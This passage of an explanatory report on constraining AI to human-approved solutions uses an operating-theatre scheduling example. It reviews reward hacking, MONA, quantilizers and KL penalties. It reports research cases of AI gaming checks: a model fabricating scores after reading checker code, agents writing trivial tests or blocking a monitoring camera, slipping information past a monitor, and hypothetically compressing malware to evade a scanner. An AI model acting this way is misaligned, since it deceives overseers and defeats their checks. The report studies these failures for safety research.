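# Limiting AI systems to human-approved solutions, and handling the proposals no expert has reviewed

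## What it means to limit an AI to approved solutions

An AI system that plans, designs or recommends can produce far more solutions than anyone has examined. Limiting it to approved solutions means letting it propose or carry out only what people have already permitted. The alternative is to let it come up with solutions nobody has seen, and to handle each one as it arises by testing it automatically, asking a person, or trying it out. People disagree about how much of this freedom to grant, partly because the same freedom can lead to both useful and harmful surprises.

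A hospital might use an AI to draw up timetables for its operating theatres, setting which surgeon operates on which patient, in which room, at what time, and with which nurses and equipment. The hospital could limit the AI with one of four rules. Under a template rule, the AI may only choose among twelve approved templates. Under a checking rule, it may use any timetable that passes automatic checks on staff hours and equipment. Under a signature rule, it may use any timetable that the theatre manager signs. Under a trial rule, it may run any timetable for a week, and the hospital keeps the timetable if waiting times fall.

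Suppose the AI proposes a timetable of a kind nobody has used, in which no surgeon has a fixed room. All ten theatres draw on one queue of patients. When a room becomes free, a team prepares the next patient there, and any suitable surgeon who is available comes to operate. The template rule rejects this plan whether it is good or bad. The checking rule allows it if nobody exceeds their hours and no two operations need the same robot at the same time, but the checks don't cover the possibility that a patient might meet the surgeon only minutes before the operation. Under the signature rule, the outcome depends on whether the manager can picture how such a day would go if an early case ran two hours over. Under the trial rule, the hospital starts using the plan on real patients on Monday.

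### Approved sets and denylists

A system's output space is everything it could produce or do in a given setting, whether text, designs, commands or physical actions. It is usually too large to inspect. For example, a hospital with ten operating theatres and eight slots in each can schedule eighty patients in 80! ways, a number with 119 digits, and assigning nurses adds further possibilities. Most of these timetables are useless, but some may be better than any the hospital uses now.

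The approved set is the part of the output space that people have permitted. An allowlist is that set written out as a list. A denylist instead lists what is forbidden and permits everything else. If nobody thought of the plan without fixed rooms, a denylist that forbids ten-hour lists and children's operations after six in the evening would let it through, while the twelve templates would exclude it. An allowlist therefore tends to fail by excluding good plans that nobody imagined, and a denylist by admitting bad ones.

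People can approve an item, a class of items or a rule, and what they have looked at differs in each case. The manager approves an item when she signs Tuesday's finished timetable, having checked it name by name. She approves a class when she permits template 4 with any day-case patients in it, because she has seen some days like that and trusts that the rest will resemble them. She approves a rule when she permits every timetable in which no nurse works more than ten hours and every case has its equipment. She may then have looked only at the test and not at any timetable. In symbols, a set of approved items is {x₁, …, xₙ}, while a rule gives {x : r(x) = 1}, where r is a test that returns 1 for a pass. The rule's set can contain timetables unlike any she has pictured.

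Each of the twelve templates is a class of timetables, since it has blanks to fill. Even the strictest arrangement in the example therefore permits an enormous number of timetables that nobody has read. Approval by rule comes close to a machine check, so "approved solutions only" can mean something very strict or quite loose.

*Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based scheduler in daily use at a Chinese hospital with about fifty active theatres. A weekly table links rooms to surgeons, teams and departments, and the software tries to match each case to the surgeon's room, then the team leader's, then the department's. It uses no machine learning. In a before-and-after comparison without a parallel control group, scheduling time fell from 7.0 to 2.0 hours a day. Staff still had a good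 deal to decide in those two hours. They spent about thirty minutes verifying the automatic assignments, an hour adjusting complex or special cases and another thirty minutes fitting in emergencies.

Steps that are each permitted can also add up to an impermissible outcome, as Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI systems that take actions. For example, each weekday's timetable might fit an approved template while the five together postpone the same frail patient every day.

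### Three senses of "novel"

A timetable may be novel because it is absent from the approved set, absent from the AI's training data, or unfamiliar to the person reviewing it. A timetable can be novel in one of these senses but not another, as high-intensity theatre lists show. In November 2022 Guy's and St Thomas' (2022), a London hospital trust, reported that its surgeons had performed eight robot-assisted prostate removals in one day, compared with six to eight in a usual week. On such a list the surgeon has two theatres and three teams, and moves from case to case without waiting for the next patient. By then the trust had treated 344 patients on 17 of these lists.

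An AI that learned from web text of 2023 may well have encountered this description, so the idea need not be new to it. The idea is still outside the approved set at a hospital whose twelve templates all give one surgeon one room, and the manager there may never have seen such a day. Public documentation does not make a practice routine everywhere. More than two years after the London report, Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust (2025) announced its first day with two high-intensity lists in parallel.

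An approved solution can also be missing from the training data, as with a template that the hospital wrote and approved last month. The manager can also know a solution well that appears in neither the templates nor the data, such as a Friday-evening arrangement she has improvised for years.

In this report, a novel proposal is a solution from the AI that is outside the approved set and that no qualified person has yet assessed. Such a proposal requires a decision about how to handle it. Whether the plan was absent from the training data affects how far to trust the AI's own estimate of it, while whether the plan is unfamiliar to the reviewer affects how far to trust the reviewer's estimate.

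### Proposing and acting

The AI proposes when it puts a draft timetable on the manager's screen. It acts when it writes the timetable into the booking system, which then texts patients their dates. Zhu and Cai place a middle stage between the two, in which the AI takes reversible actions under approval. Shadow mode separates proposing from acting most cleanly, because the AI generates timetables while the hospital keeps using its own, so nothing the AI produces affects a patient. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, recommend it as the first stage of any local evaluation.

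Outside shadow mode, the line between proposing and acting blurs easily. Suppose the manager receives forty drafts each morning and has twenty minutes to review them, or thirty seconds each. After a month without a bad draft, she starts accepting them all without reading them. The AI still has no permission to act, yet every draft reaches patients as if it did. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warns that people who must approve many decisions have to make each one quickly, and that approval can become a rubber stamp. Haimovich and Fazel want hospitals to log every override of a scheduling system. That helps, but a month without overrides could equally mean that the scheduler made no mistakes or that the manager wasn't paying attention.

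A system can also reach a forbidden result through a permitted message. Shavit and colleagues describe an AI that is allowed to send email and uses it to persuade someone to take an action the AI is not allowed to take. A scheduler without authority to cancel operations might tell a ward that a patient's slot looks doubtful, and the ward might then cancel the operation.

### Filters, verifiers and human review

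Hospitals and software developers can put several kinds of check between a proposal and its effects. One is a filter, which blocks outputs before they take effect, based on what they look like. It might compare each timetable with last year's and stop those that look too different. It can miss a harmful plan that looks ordinary, such as a Thursday timetable that books a frail patient when intensive care is full, and it may well stop a high-intensity list that would have worked.

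A verifier tests whether a proposal meets a specification, which is an exact statement of a requirement, regardless of who or what produced the proposal. A verifier for staff hours adds up each nurse's shifts and compares the total with the limit, using the same test for strange and familiar timetables. It can miss anything the specification leaves out. If nobody wrote down the number of recovery beds, a timetable that sends eleven patients at noon to a unit with six beds will pass. Zhu and Cai describe the same problem in software, where test suites capture only part of what the developers intended, and tests that an AI generates can share its mistaken assumptions.

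In human review, also called human-in-the-loop, a person accepts or rejects a proposal before anyone carries it out. The reviewer combines what the screen shows with knowledge nobody has written down, such as which surgeon always runs late. She can miss what the screen omits, what she has no time to read, and what is outside her experience. Haimovich and Fazel therefore want scheduling software to show the consequences of a change, including which cases it would delay or cancel.

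Two numbers describe how well any of these checks performs. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals it stops, and the false rejection rate is the share of good proposals it stops. Neither means much alone, since a check that stops every proposal has a perfect catch rate.

### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

The trial rule resembles reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI. A system acts and receives a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts it so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer, so the method can find solutions no person suggested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes training on human feedback from training on automatic checks of outcomes, which is used mainly in mathematics and coding. In approval-based training, the reward is an overseer's verdict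 on an action rather than its measured result. A reward for scheduling operating theatres might fall with every minute of delay and every hour of overtime. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty* (2025) combines competing objectives in one reward and leaves supervisor overrides to future work. Haimovich and Fazel describe a simulation with 500 replications in which reinforcement learning cut total delay by 42.9% and same-day cancellations by 54.8% against a simulated baseline. They caution that hospitals should not expect those savings in practice, and their review includes no trial in a working hospital.

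Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on computing tasks that contained shortcuts. One task was to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. The automatic checker confirmed only that the report contained numbers in the right format and that a model file existed. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, invented plausible scores and saved an empty file, and its submission passed every check. The rate at which models exploited shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but was then trained mainly on worked examples. The gap suggests that reinforcement learning plays a role, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because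 the two models differ in all of their later training.

It is less clear how deep the problem goes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents it as a structural consequence of using capable models to optimise a stand-in for the real goal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, is more cautious. It recommends auditing for reward hacking wherever the reward is imperfect, but draws no general conclusion about scale from differences between models. Thaman's results offer some support for each view. Closing off the shortcuts reduced exploits by 87.7% without lowering task success, but models with near-zero exploit rates on the standard tasks exploited more on harder versions.

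People do the same when they are given targets. In the early 2000s, the English government rated hospitals partly on waiting times. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how one major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not count. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, which is probably an underestimate. A scheduler under the trial rule could do the same, and a one-week trial would be too short to show the damage. The targets did coincide with large reported improvements. By March 2003, hardly anyone in England was recorded as waiting over a year for admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland and 22% in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

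Waiting lists also shrink for reasons that are hard to identify from the total. According to NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026), about 14% of removals since 2021 do not appear in the figures for completed pathways. The reasons for these removals resemble those for the reported ones, so they are not in themselves a sign of gaming. But the rule "keep it if waits fall" needs a more exact specification than it seems to.

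### Four views and the questions between them

Each of the hospital's rules corresponds to a general view about AI. One is that a system should stay within what people have approved, because nobody can vouch for a solution they have not considered. Another is that a system should be free to propose anything and verifiers should check the proposals, since they can test far more than people can read. A third is that a person should decide on every consequential proposal, since people know things that no specification contains. The most permissive is that systems should act and people should judge them by results, because a good solution can look wrong to experts at first, as Move 37 did when the Go program AlphaGo played it in 2016.

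Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether anyone can confine a model's outputs to an approved set, when a permitted message or a series of permitted steps may lead outside it. The second is how well people judge solutions they did not expect. The signature rule depends on this judgment, and so does the template rule once somebody proposes a thirteenth template. The third is when anyone may act on a proposal that no expert has reviewed. A hospital might reasonably allow this for a new order of day cases and refuse it for the plan without fixed rooms.

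## The case for keeping a model within what people approve

Human experts can follow only some of the strategies that a capable system might find. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) picture the strategies experts can follow as lying under a spotlight, and AlphaGo's play showed that reinforcement learning can lead a system outside it. When a system earns a high reward with a plan nobody understands, the plan may be a discovery, or it may be a bad plan in a situation where the reward no longer measures what its designers cared about. An overseer may be unable to tell which, or may not notice anything unusual. Better checking might let experts follow more strategies, but perhaps not enough, so Farquhar and colleagues look for ways to keep the system within the range experts can follow.

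A fixed menu, such as the hospital's twelve templates, is a crude way to keep a model within what people approve. Training offers subtler limits, which can allow a plan that nobody has listed. A developer can train a system to seek a person's approval for each action, or keep it close to what people already do.

### Approval-directed agents

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the approval version in 2014, in *Approval directed agents*. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the agent predicts these ratings, the overseer does not have to look at every action.

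A scheduler designed to minimise waits would search for the timetable with the shortest waits, achieved by any means. An approval-directed scheduler would search for the timetable that the theatre manager would rate highest if she had an afternoon to study it. It would propose the plan without fixed rooms only if she would favour it after that study. The approved set is therefore defined by a rule, which excludes timetables whose merits she could not recognise. In chess, such an agent would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which are not always the best ones.

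Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage when a model is kept within what people approve. Suppose a manager who rates an AI scheduler's timetables is tired and would approve almost anything after a glance. The scheduler then produces sloppy timetables that a tired manager would accept, but nothing rewards it for working against her, and she can fix the problem by rating more carefully. A capable system with a badly written goal is more dangerous, because it does better at that goal if nobody notices the error and corrects it.

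The overseer's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano gives the example of an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent also believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, because a short delay hardly matters, the agent takes the detour.

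This approach depends on predicting what the overseer would say, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that this was safe. In a comment on a related design, Yudkowsky (2015) considered a system that asks a person occasional questions and predicts her answers to the rest. If it simulates 99 answers and then asks her the hundredth question, she will not have seen the others. Had she seen all hundred, she might have noticed where they were heading.

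His broader worry was that a predictor of human approval might generalise badly. It might learn from years of the manager's decisions that she approves whatever shortens delays. That rule would match her decisions on every ordinary day, but it would also predict her approval of a timetable that shortens delays by turning away difficult patients, which she would reject at once.

Christiano is sceptical that this is a serious problem. He argues that even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that people tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them. The predictor also does not have to be right about every strange case, as long as it is unsure enough to ask, because the overseer can rate asking highly. In high-stakes settings, he would have the overseer sometimes require the agent to ask even when it has predicted correctly, so that it also asks when it is confident but wrong.

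Christiano's reply is most convincing for familiar kinds of action, but a scheduler that searches millions of timetables for the highest predicted rating is not choosing among familiar cases. A timetable can rank first because it is good or because it is overrated, and a longer search will probably find more of the overrated ones. Christiano left open whether such an agent could be very useful without an extremely capable overseer, and whether anyone could build an intelligent one without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it.

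### How MONA replaces the agent's foresight with the overseer's

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns a similar idea into a training method. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that none of them would have earned alone. For example, an agent that writes the tests for a piece of software and then the software itself could write weak tests in the first step so that bad software passes them in the second.

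Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits an early action with the rewards that come later. In a situation s, it trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the action, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for the steps that follow. γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The agent therefore learns to take actions that lead to later rewards, whether or not anyone understands how those actions help.

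MONA cuts the objective to r(s, a), the reward for the current step. Training then gives the agent no credit for what an action makes possible later. By itself this would produce a short-sighted agent, with no reason to do useful work that pays off only at a later step. MONA therefore adds an approval term, and the agent learns to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer.

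Suppose an agent can write ten easy tests or ten thorough ones, and a checker that looks only at whether each test is correct gives either set 1.0. The agent's code then passes all the easy tests, earning another 1.0, but only 60% of the thorough ones, earning 0.6. Ordinary training with γ = 1 adds the two rewards, giving 2.0 for the easy set and 1.6 for the thorough set, which pushes the agent towards easy tests. MONA counts only the first reward, which is 1.0 for either set, so it removes that push even if the overseer never thought of easy tests as a way to cheat. If the overseer adds 0.2 for tests that cover unusual inputs, the thorough set earns more under MONA.

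Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current situation, its current reward and the approval it receives now, but no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. Because approval is needed only during training, the overseer can take a long time to judge an action, and could even hold a prediction market or commission a research project. But the approval must not depend on how the agent's action turned out.

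### Two experiments with MONA

The test-writing example comes from an experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. For each short Python problem, the model first wrote ten test cases. Another language model scored them from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, ignoring how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for training to improve it by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this also subtly affected what the model tried.

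The researchers trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was that in ordinary training, the reward for the code also counted towards the choice of tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, in some cases all with the same expected output, so that trivial code could pass. Both versions tried this during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The ordinary version earned a higher observed score, but the MONA version did better on high-quality tests not used in training, so a developer who saw only the observed scores would have picked the worse model.

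The experimenters left the gap in the checker on purpose, and the task had only two steps. The result is good evidence that MONA can remove an incentive of this kind, but it provides little information about how often such incentives arise in practical training or how MONA performs over hundreds of steps.

One experiment tested longer sequences in a simple grid world, where an agent has to push one block into a hole monitored by a camera. The episode ends when the camera records a block going in. The agent earns 1 point for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. It can score twice by first pushing a block into the camera's line of sight. With a limit of 50 steps, this trick earns at least 1.5 points, compared with less than 1 for the intended behaviour.

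Here the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised. It learned to block the camera with long horizons, but not with a horizon of one step, which is MONA. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors they found horizons at which it performed strongly without blocking the camera. So the overseer's foresight need not be perfect. But the researchers calculated the approval in this world from a policy that already behaved as intended, so the overseer in effect knew the solution beforehand. In a third experiment, on simulated decisions with a monitor, the model learned to slip forbidden information past the monitor under ordinary training but not under MONA.

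### Where the approval comes from

In MONA, the hacking returns if the overseer waits to see how a plan turns out before approving it, as an overseer might reasonably want to do. Suppose the overseer rates the agent's tests by giving them to a separate, unchanging program that writes code, and approves whichever tests that program passes. The easy tests now earn 1.0 for correctness and 1.0 for approval, while the thorough ones earn 1.0 and 0.6. The totals are again 2.0 and 1.6, but now within one step. MONA removed the later reward from the agent's objective, and the overseer's approval has put it back. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen when they based approval on how a fixed copy of a model finished a task, and the trained model learned to exploit the fixed one.

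They describe several ways to construct approval, and expect safety to fall as approval depends more on outcomes. At the cautious end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help her complete the task herself. This is very restrictive, because she must be able to carry out the whole plan. Evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one, so she can instead predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without watching what it does next. The team expects this to be the right choice in many cases. She could also ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders who foresee a high score might bid the plan up without revealing that the score comes from a trick. At the other end, the overseer runs the whole plan in the world and rewards the agent for the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

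In practice, a developer would probably train a model to supply the approval, since people cannot rate every step. Heath (2026) tried this in the camera grid world in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He first confirmed the original contrast from the DeepMind team's released result files, without repeating their long training runs. In those files, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up blocking the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaving as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA and exact approval ended up blocking the camera in 0.0% and behaving as intended in 99.9%.

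Heath then replaced the exact approval with two learned classifiers, one predicting the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The reward was the first probability minus the second. In his best run with these classifiers, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and mostly failed to do the task at all.

| Version in the camera world | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended |
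|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released results) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released results) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that can hardly push a block into a hole has little chance to cheat at the task. His training runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, and he ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one. The design also relies on a classifier trained to recognise hacking, so somebody must already be able to label examples of it, whereas MONA was attractive because nobody had to.

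### What approval gives up

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and a chatbot could flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues think such tricks are often easier to catch than long schemes, but this depends on dividing the task into steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. For a very capable system, those steps might have to be short, and nobody knows how short. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model that acquired a tendency to cheat from another source could still act on it.

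The larger drawback is that good ideas may be lost. Almost by definition, a MONA agent earns less reward than one with ordinary training. A move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible for it to learn, because human experts did not foresee what the move would achieve. The same might be true of the plan without fixed rooms if the manager cannot picture how it would work. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, raises a similar concern about systems that learn to imitate people who consult copies of the system. These systems will fall short if hard problems require flashes of insight that no arrangement of people consulting one another can reproduce, but they need not if a suitably trained person can always break a hard task into easier ones.

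It is unclear how much this matters. An overseer can approve a surprising proposal if someone explains it well, and the agent can do that before she rates it. A scheduler might show the manager an hour-by-hour simulation of a day so she can see why nobody needs a fixed room. But her approval then depends partly on how persuasive the explanation is, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain itself can make single-step hacking more likely.

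MONA's creators did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025, which they considered too weak, and in uses too low in stakes, to justify the loss in performance. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, unless a developer could not tolerate even rare disguised failures and did not trust the monitor to find them all. In that case, ordinary training against the monitor could make matters worse. Suppose an agent that is meant to earn money using a computer starts sending malicious software, and a scanner catches it. If the developer then penalizes the agent in training for setting off the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, training does not reward compression unless an overseer sees some benefit in it.

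### Quantilizers

A developer can start from what people do instead of what they would approve. This starting point is called a base policy, a trusted pattern of behaviour usually learned from people. The simplest way to stay near it is to copy it, but a system that only copies the hospital's staff will schedule no better than they do.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a compromise she called a quantilizer, which picks at random from among the better actions that the base policy might have taken. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taking the single highest-scoring action causes trouble because the score leaves out things the AI's designers care about.

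Each action has a base probability, which is the probability that the base policy takes it. The system ranks the actions by how useful they seem, then goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. When q is 1, the system copies the base policy. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser, though only among actions the base policy might take.

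Since the system squeezes all its choices into a fraction q of the base policy's behaviour, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy.

With q = 0.1, expected harm is at most ten times that of the base policy. Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 timetables staff might write would put a patient in danger. The scheduler ranks 10,000 such timetables by predicted delay and picks one at random from the best 1,000. If the dangerous timetable is among those 1,000, the scheduler picks it one day in 1,000, which is ten times the staff's rate; otherwise it never picks it. A maximiser would pick the dangerous timetable every day if it ranked first, which it might well do, for instance by leaving out recovery time.

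Quantilizers are attractive because their bound on risk covers any harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. A quantilizer needs only a base policy that is already fairly safe, whereas a verifier needs a specification. The base policy must be safer when the stakes are higher, because a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can multiply a the risk of a catastrophe by up to ten, and ten times a small risk may still be too much. The bound also limits good surprises. If staff would propose the plan without fixed rooms once in a million timetables, the same quantilizer would propose it at most once in 100,000.

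Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If the scheduler chooses each weekday separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of five days can become up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as it was when staff made the schedule. This matters for harms that build up, such as postponing the same frail patient every day. The hospital could have the scheduler choose a whole week at once, which restores the limit of ten times but leaves much less room to improve each day.

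Building a quantilizer is harder than defining one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling, under suitable conditions, from a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data. A simple version would draw many timetables from a model of the staff's own work and pick one from the best tenth. This takes a lot of computation when q is small, and the samples are only as trustworthy as the model. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a remark in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

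### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. They train a model for reward but subtract a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from the base policy. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖b) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/b(a)],

where p(a) is the probability that the trained model takes action a, and the sum runs over all actions. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A model that always takes an action the base policy takes once in 1,000 times has a divergence of about 10 bits. For an action that the base policy takes once in a million times, it is about 20 bits, and for one it never takes, the divergence is infinite. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 stays within about 3.3 bits.

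Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that training a language model for reward alone collapses its varied outputs into a degenerate distribution. Adding a KL penalty makes the training amount to updating the base policy as if the reward were evidence. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best trained model takes action a with a probability proportional to b(a) × exp(r(a)/λ), where b(a) is the base policy's probability of taking a and r(a) is the reward for it.

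Under this formula, the scheduler's choices depend heavily on λ. Suppose staff write an ordinary timetable 999 times in 1,000 and a reckless one once, and the reward is 0 for the ordinary timetable and 1 for the reckless one. The trained scheduler chooses the reckless timetable about 0.3% of the time with λ = 1, and about 96% of the time with λ = 0.1. If the staff would never write the reckless timetable, so that b(a) is exactly 0, no reward can make the scheduler choose it.

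The penalty also causes trouble when the base policy's actions vary too little. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports a test with a base policy whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. The experimenters kept that average fixed and reduced the variation around it. As the variation shrank towards zero, the penalty grew extremely large and training became unstable, in some cases preventing the system from learning good behaviour. A learned base policy therefore needs enough variation in its actions for training to work.

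### When the base policy is only a prediction

A language model's base policy predicts what people would write, and it rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the penalty for departing from the base policy unreliable for controlling a very capable system.

The case begins with a gap between what training achieves and what safety requires. Training a predictor on people's behaviour makes it give a high probability to what people do. The penalty then keeps the trained system close to the predictor, but not necessarily to the people. Suppose a trusted manager never cancels an operation without telling the patient, and the predictor gives this a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence of the manager's behaviour from the predictor is less than 0.01 bits. A scheduler that matches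 the predictor exactly, and so cancels this way 0.5% of the time, receives no penalty. Yet its KL divergence from the manager is infinite, because it sometimes does something she never does.

A gap of 0.5% might be tolerable, but the argument becomes more worrying in situations that the training data does not cover. There, a careful predictor has to remain uncertain about what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to take those actions if they earn a high reward. Cohen and colleagues add that plans for getting nearly maximal reward are often simple enough for a short computer program to specify. A predictor that favours simple explanations will be especially slow to rule such plans out.

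Their main theorem makes this precise for an idealised predictor that assigns a prior weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, halving the weight for each extra bit in the hypothesis's program. Suppose the predictor has learned from ten years of a manager's timetables. One hypothesis is that she will carry on as before. Another is that she will do so until the first day that two theatres lose power together, and then do whatever maximises the recorded score. If no such day has occurred, the two hypotheses fit the data equally well, but the second needs a longer program to describe the event and the switch. If the extra length is 20 bits, the second has about a millionth of the weight of the first.

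Even a probability of one in a million keeps the total divergence to about 20 bits. On the day of the power failure, the scheduler can begin to maximise the score and continue indefinitely, and a lifetime limit of 20 bits would not prevent it. Each strange action raises the probability the predictor assigns to the strange hypothesis, so later strange actions add less divergence.

In the theorem, K(x) stands for the length of the shortest program that specifies x. If an event E has never happened before, then when it happens there is a policy that earns as close to the maximum as one likes, with a divergence from the predictor of less than

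[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2.

The constant d is small and covers basic machinery such as a search procedure. U is the reward the system maximises, v is the value it aims for, and ξ is the probability the predictor gave to everything that has happened so far. The formula does not include the number of human examples. More examples help only by using up the simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this helps extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

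This theorem is several steps away from showing a practical danger. Its predictor is an ideal that nobody can compute. The theorem shows that a harmful policy can fit within the budget, but a system would still have to be capable enough to find that policy. The danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward requires something unacceptable, such as seizing control of the reward. A tight enough budget would exclude the policy, but it would also prevent most of the improvement that training is meant to produce.

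The evidence from existing models is modest. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, a predictive model released without reinforcement learning. They found that Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the trained system exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that models of the time were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes. The experiment supports the claims about open-minded predictors and their exploitation, but it does not show whether near-maximal reward comes from simple policies in practice.

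Replacing the KL measure does not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues argue that other measures do much worse, and give total variation distance as an example. It measures how much probability the system has moved between actions, so moving 1% onto something people never do gets the same penalty as moving 1% between two ordinary actions. The KL penalty for moving it onto something the base policy never does would be infinite.

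They would change the base policy instead. Their proposed predictor asks a person for help when it is uncertain what the person would do. In theory, this avoids the failure because the system cannot exploit the predictor's open-mindedness. The proposal resembles Christiano's suggestion that an overseer should reward an agent for consulting her. But the ideal version is impossible to compute, and they had no practical approximation to test. If it did work, a hospital that met many new situations would receive many questions, and its staff would need time to answer them well.

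### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician, an early medical system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained it on intensive-care records using reinforcement learning and restricted it to treatments that doctors had often given. This restriction avoids part of the problem with learned predictors because it excludes rare treatments entirely. A learned predictor would leave a rare treatment with a small probability, which a high enough reward could magnify.

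It also means the system can combine familiar doses in new ways but cannot discover a treatment that doctors hardly ever try. Frequency is only a rough guide to safety. A dose that is common among patients with similar records may still be wrong for one of them because of something the doctor saw but nobody recorded. Komorowski and colleagues found that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations. That is encouraging, but those patients may have been easier to treat, and we cannot tell from past records whether following the system would have saved the others.

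## The case for checking proposals by machine

Supporters of machine checking would let a system depart further from familiar practice than the AI Clinician could. They want people to approve a requirement instead of solutions, and to let the system use any proposal that provably meets that requirement, however strange it looks. The hospital's checking rule works this way.

A persuasive explanation that might sway a manager has no effect on a program that adds up nurses' hours. But for such a check to work, somebody has to define what the hospital wants precisely enough to test proposals against it, and testing a proposal has to be easier than coming up with one.

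### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an especially ambitious version of this view. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee, which has three components. The specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

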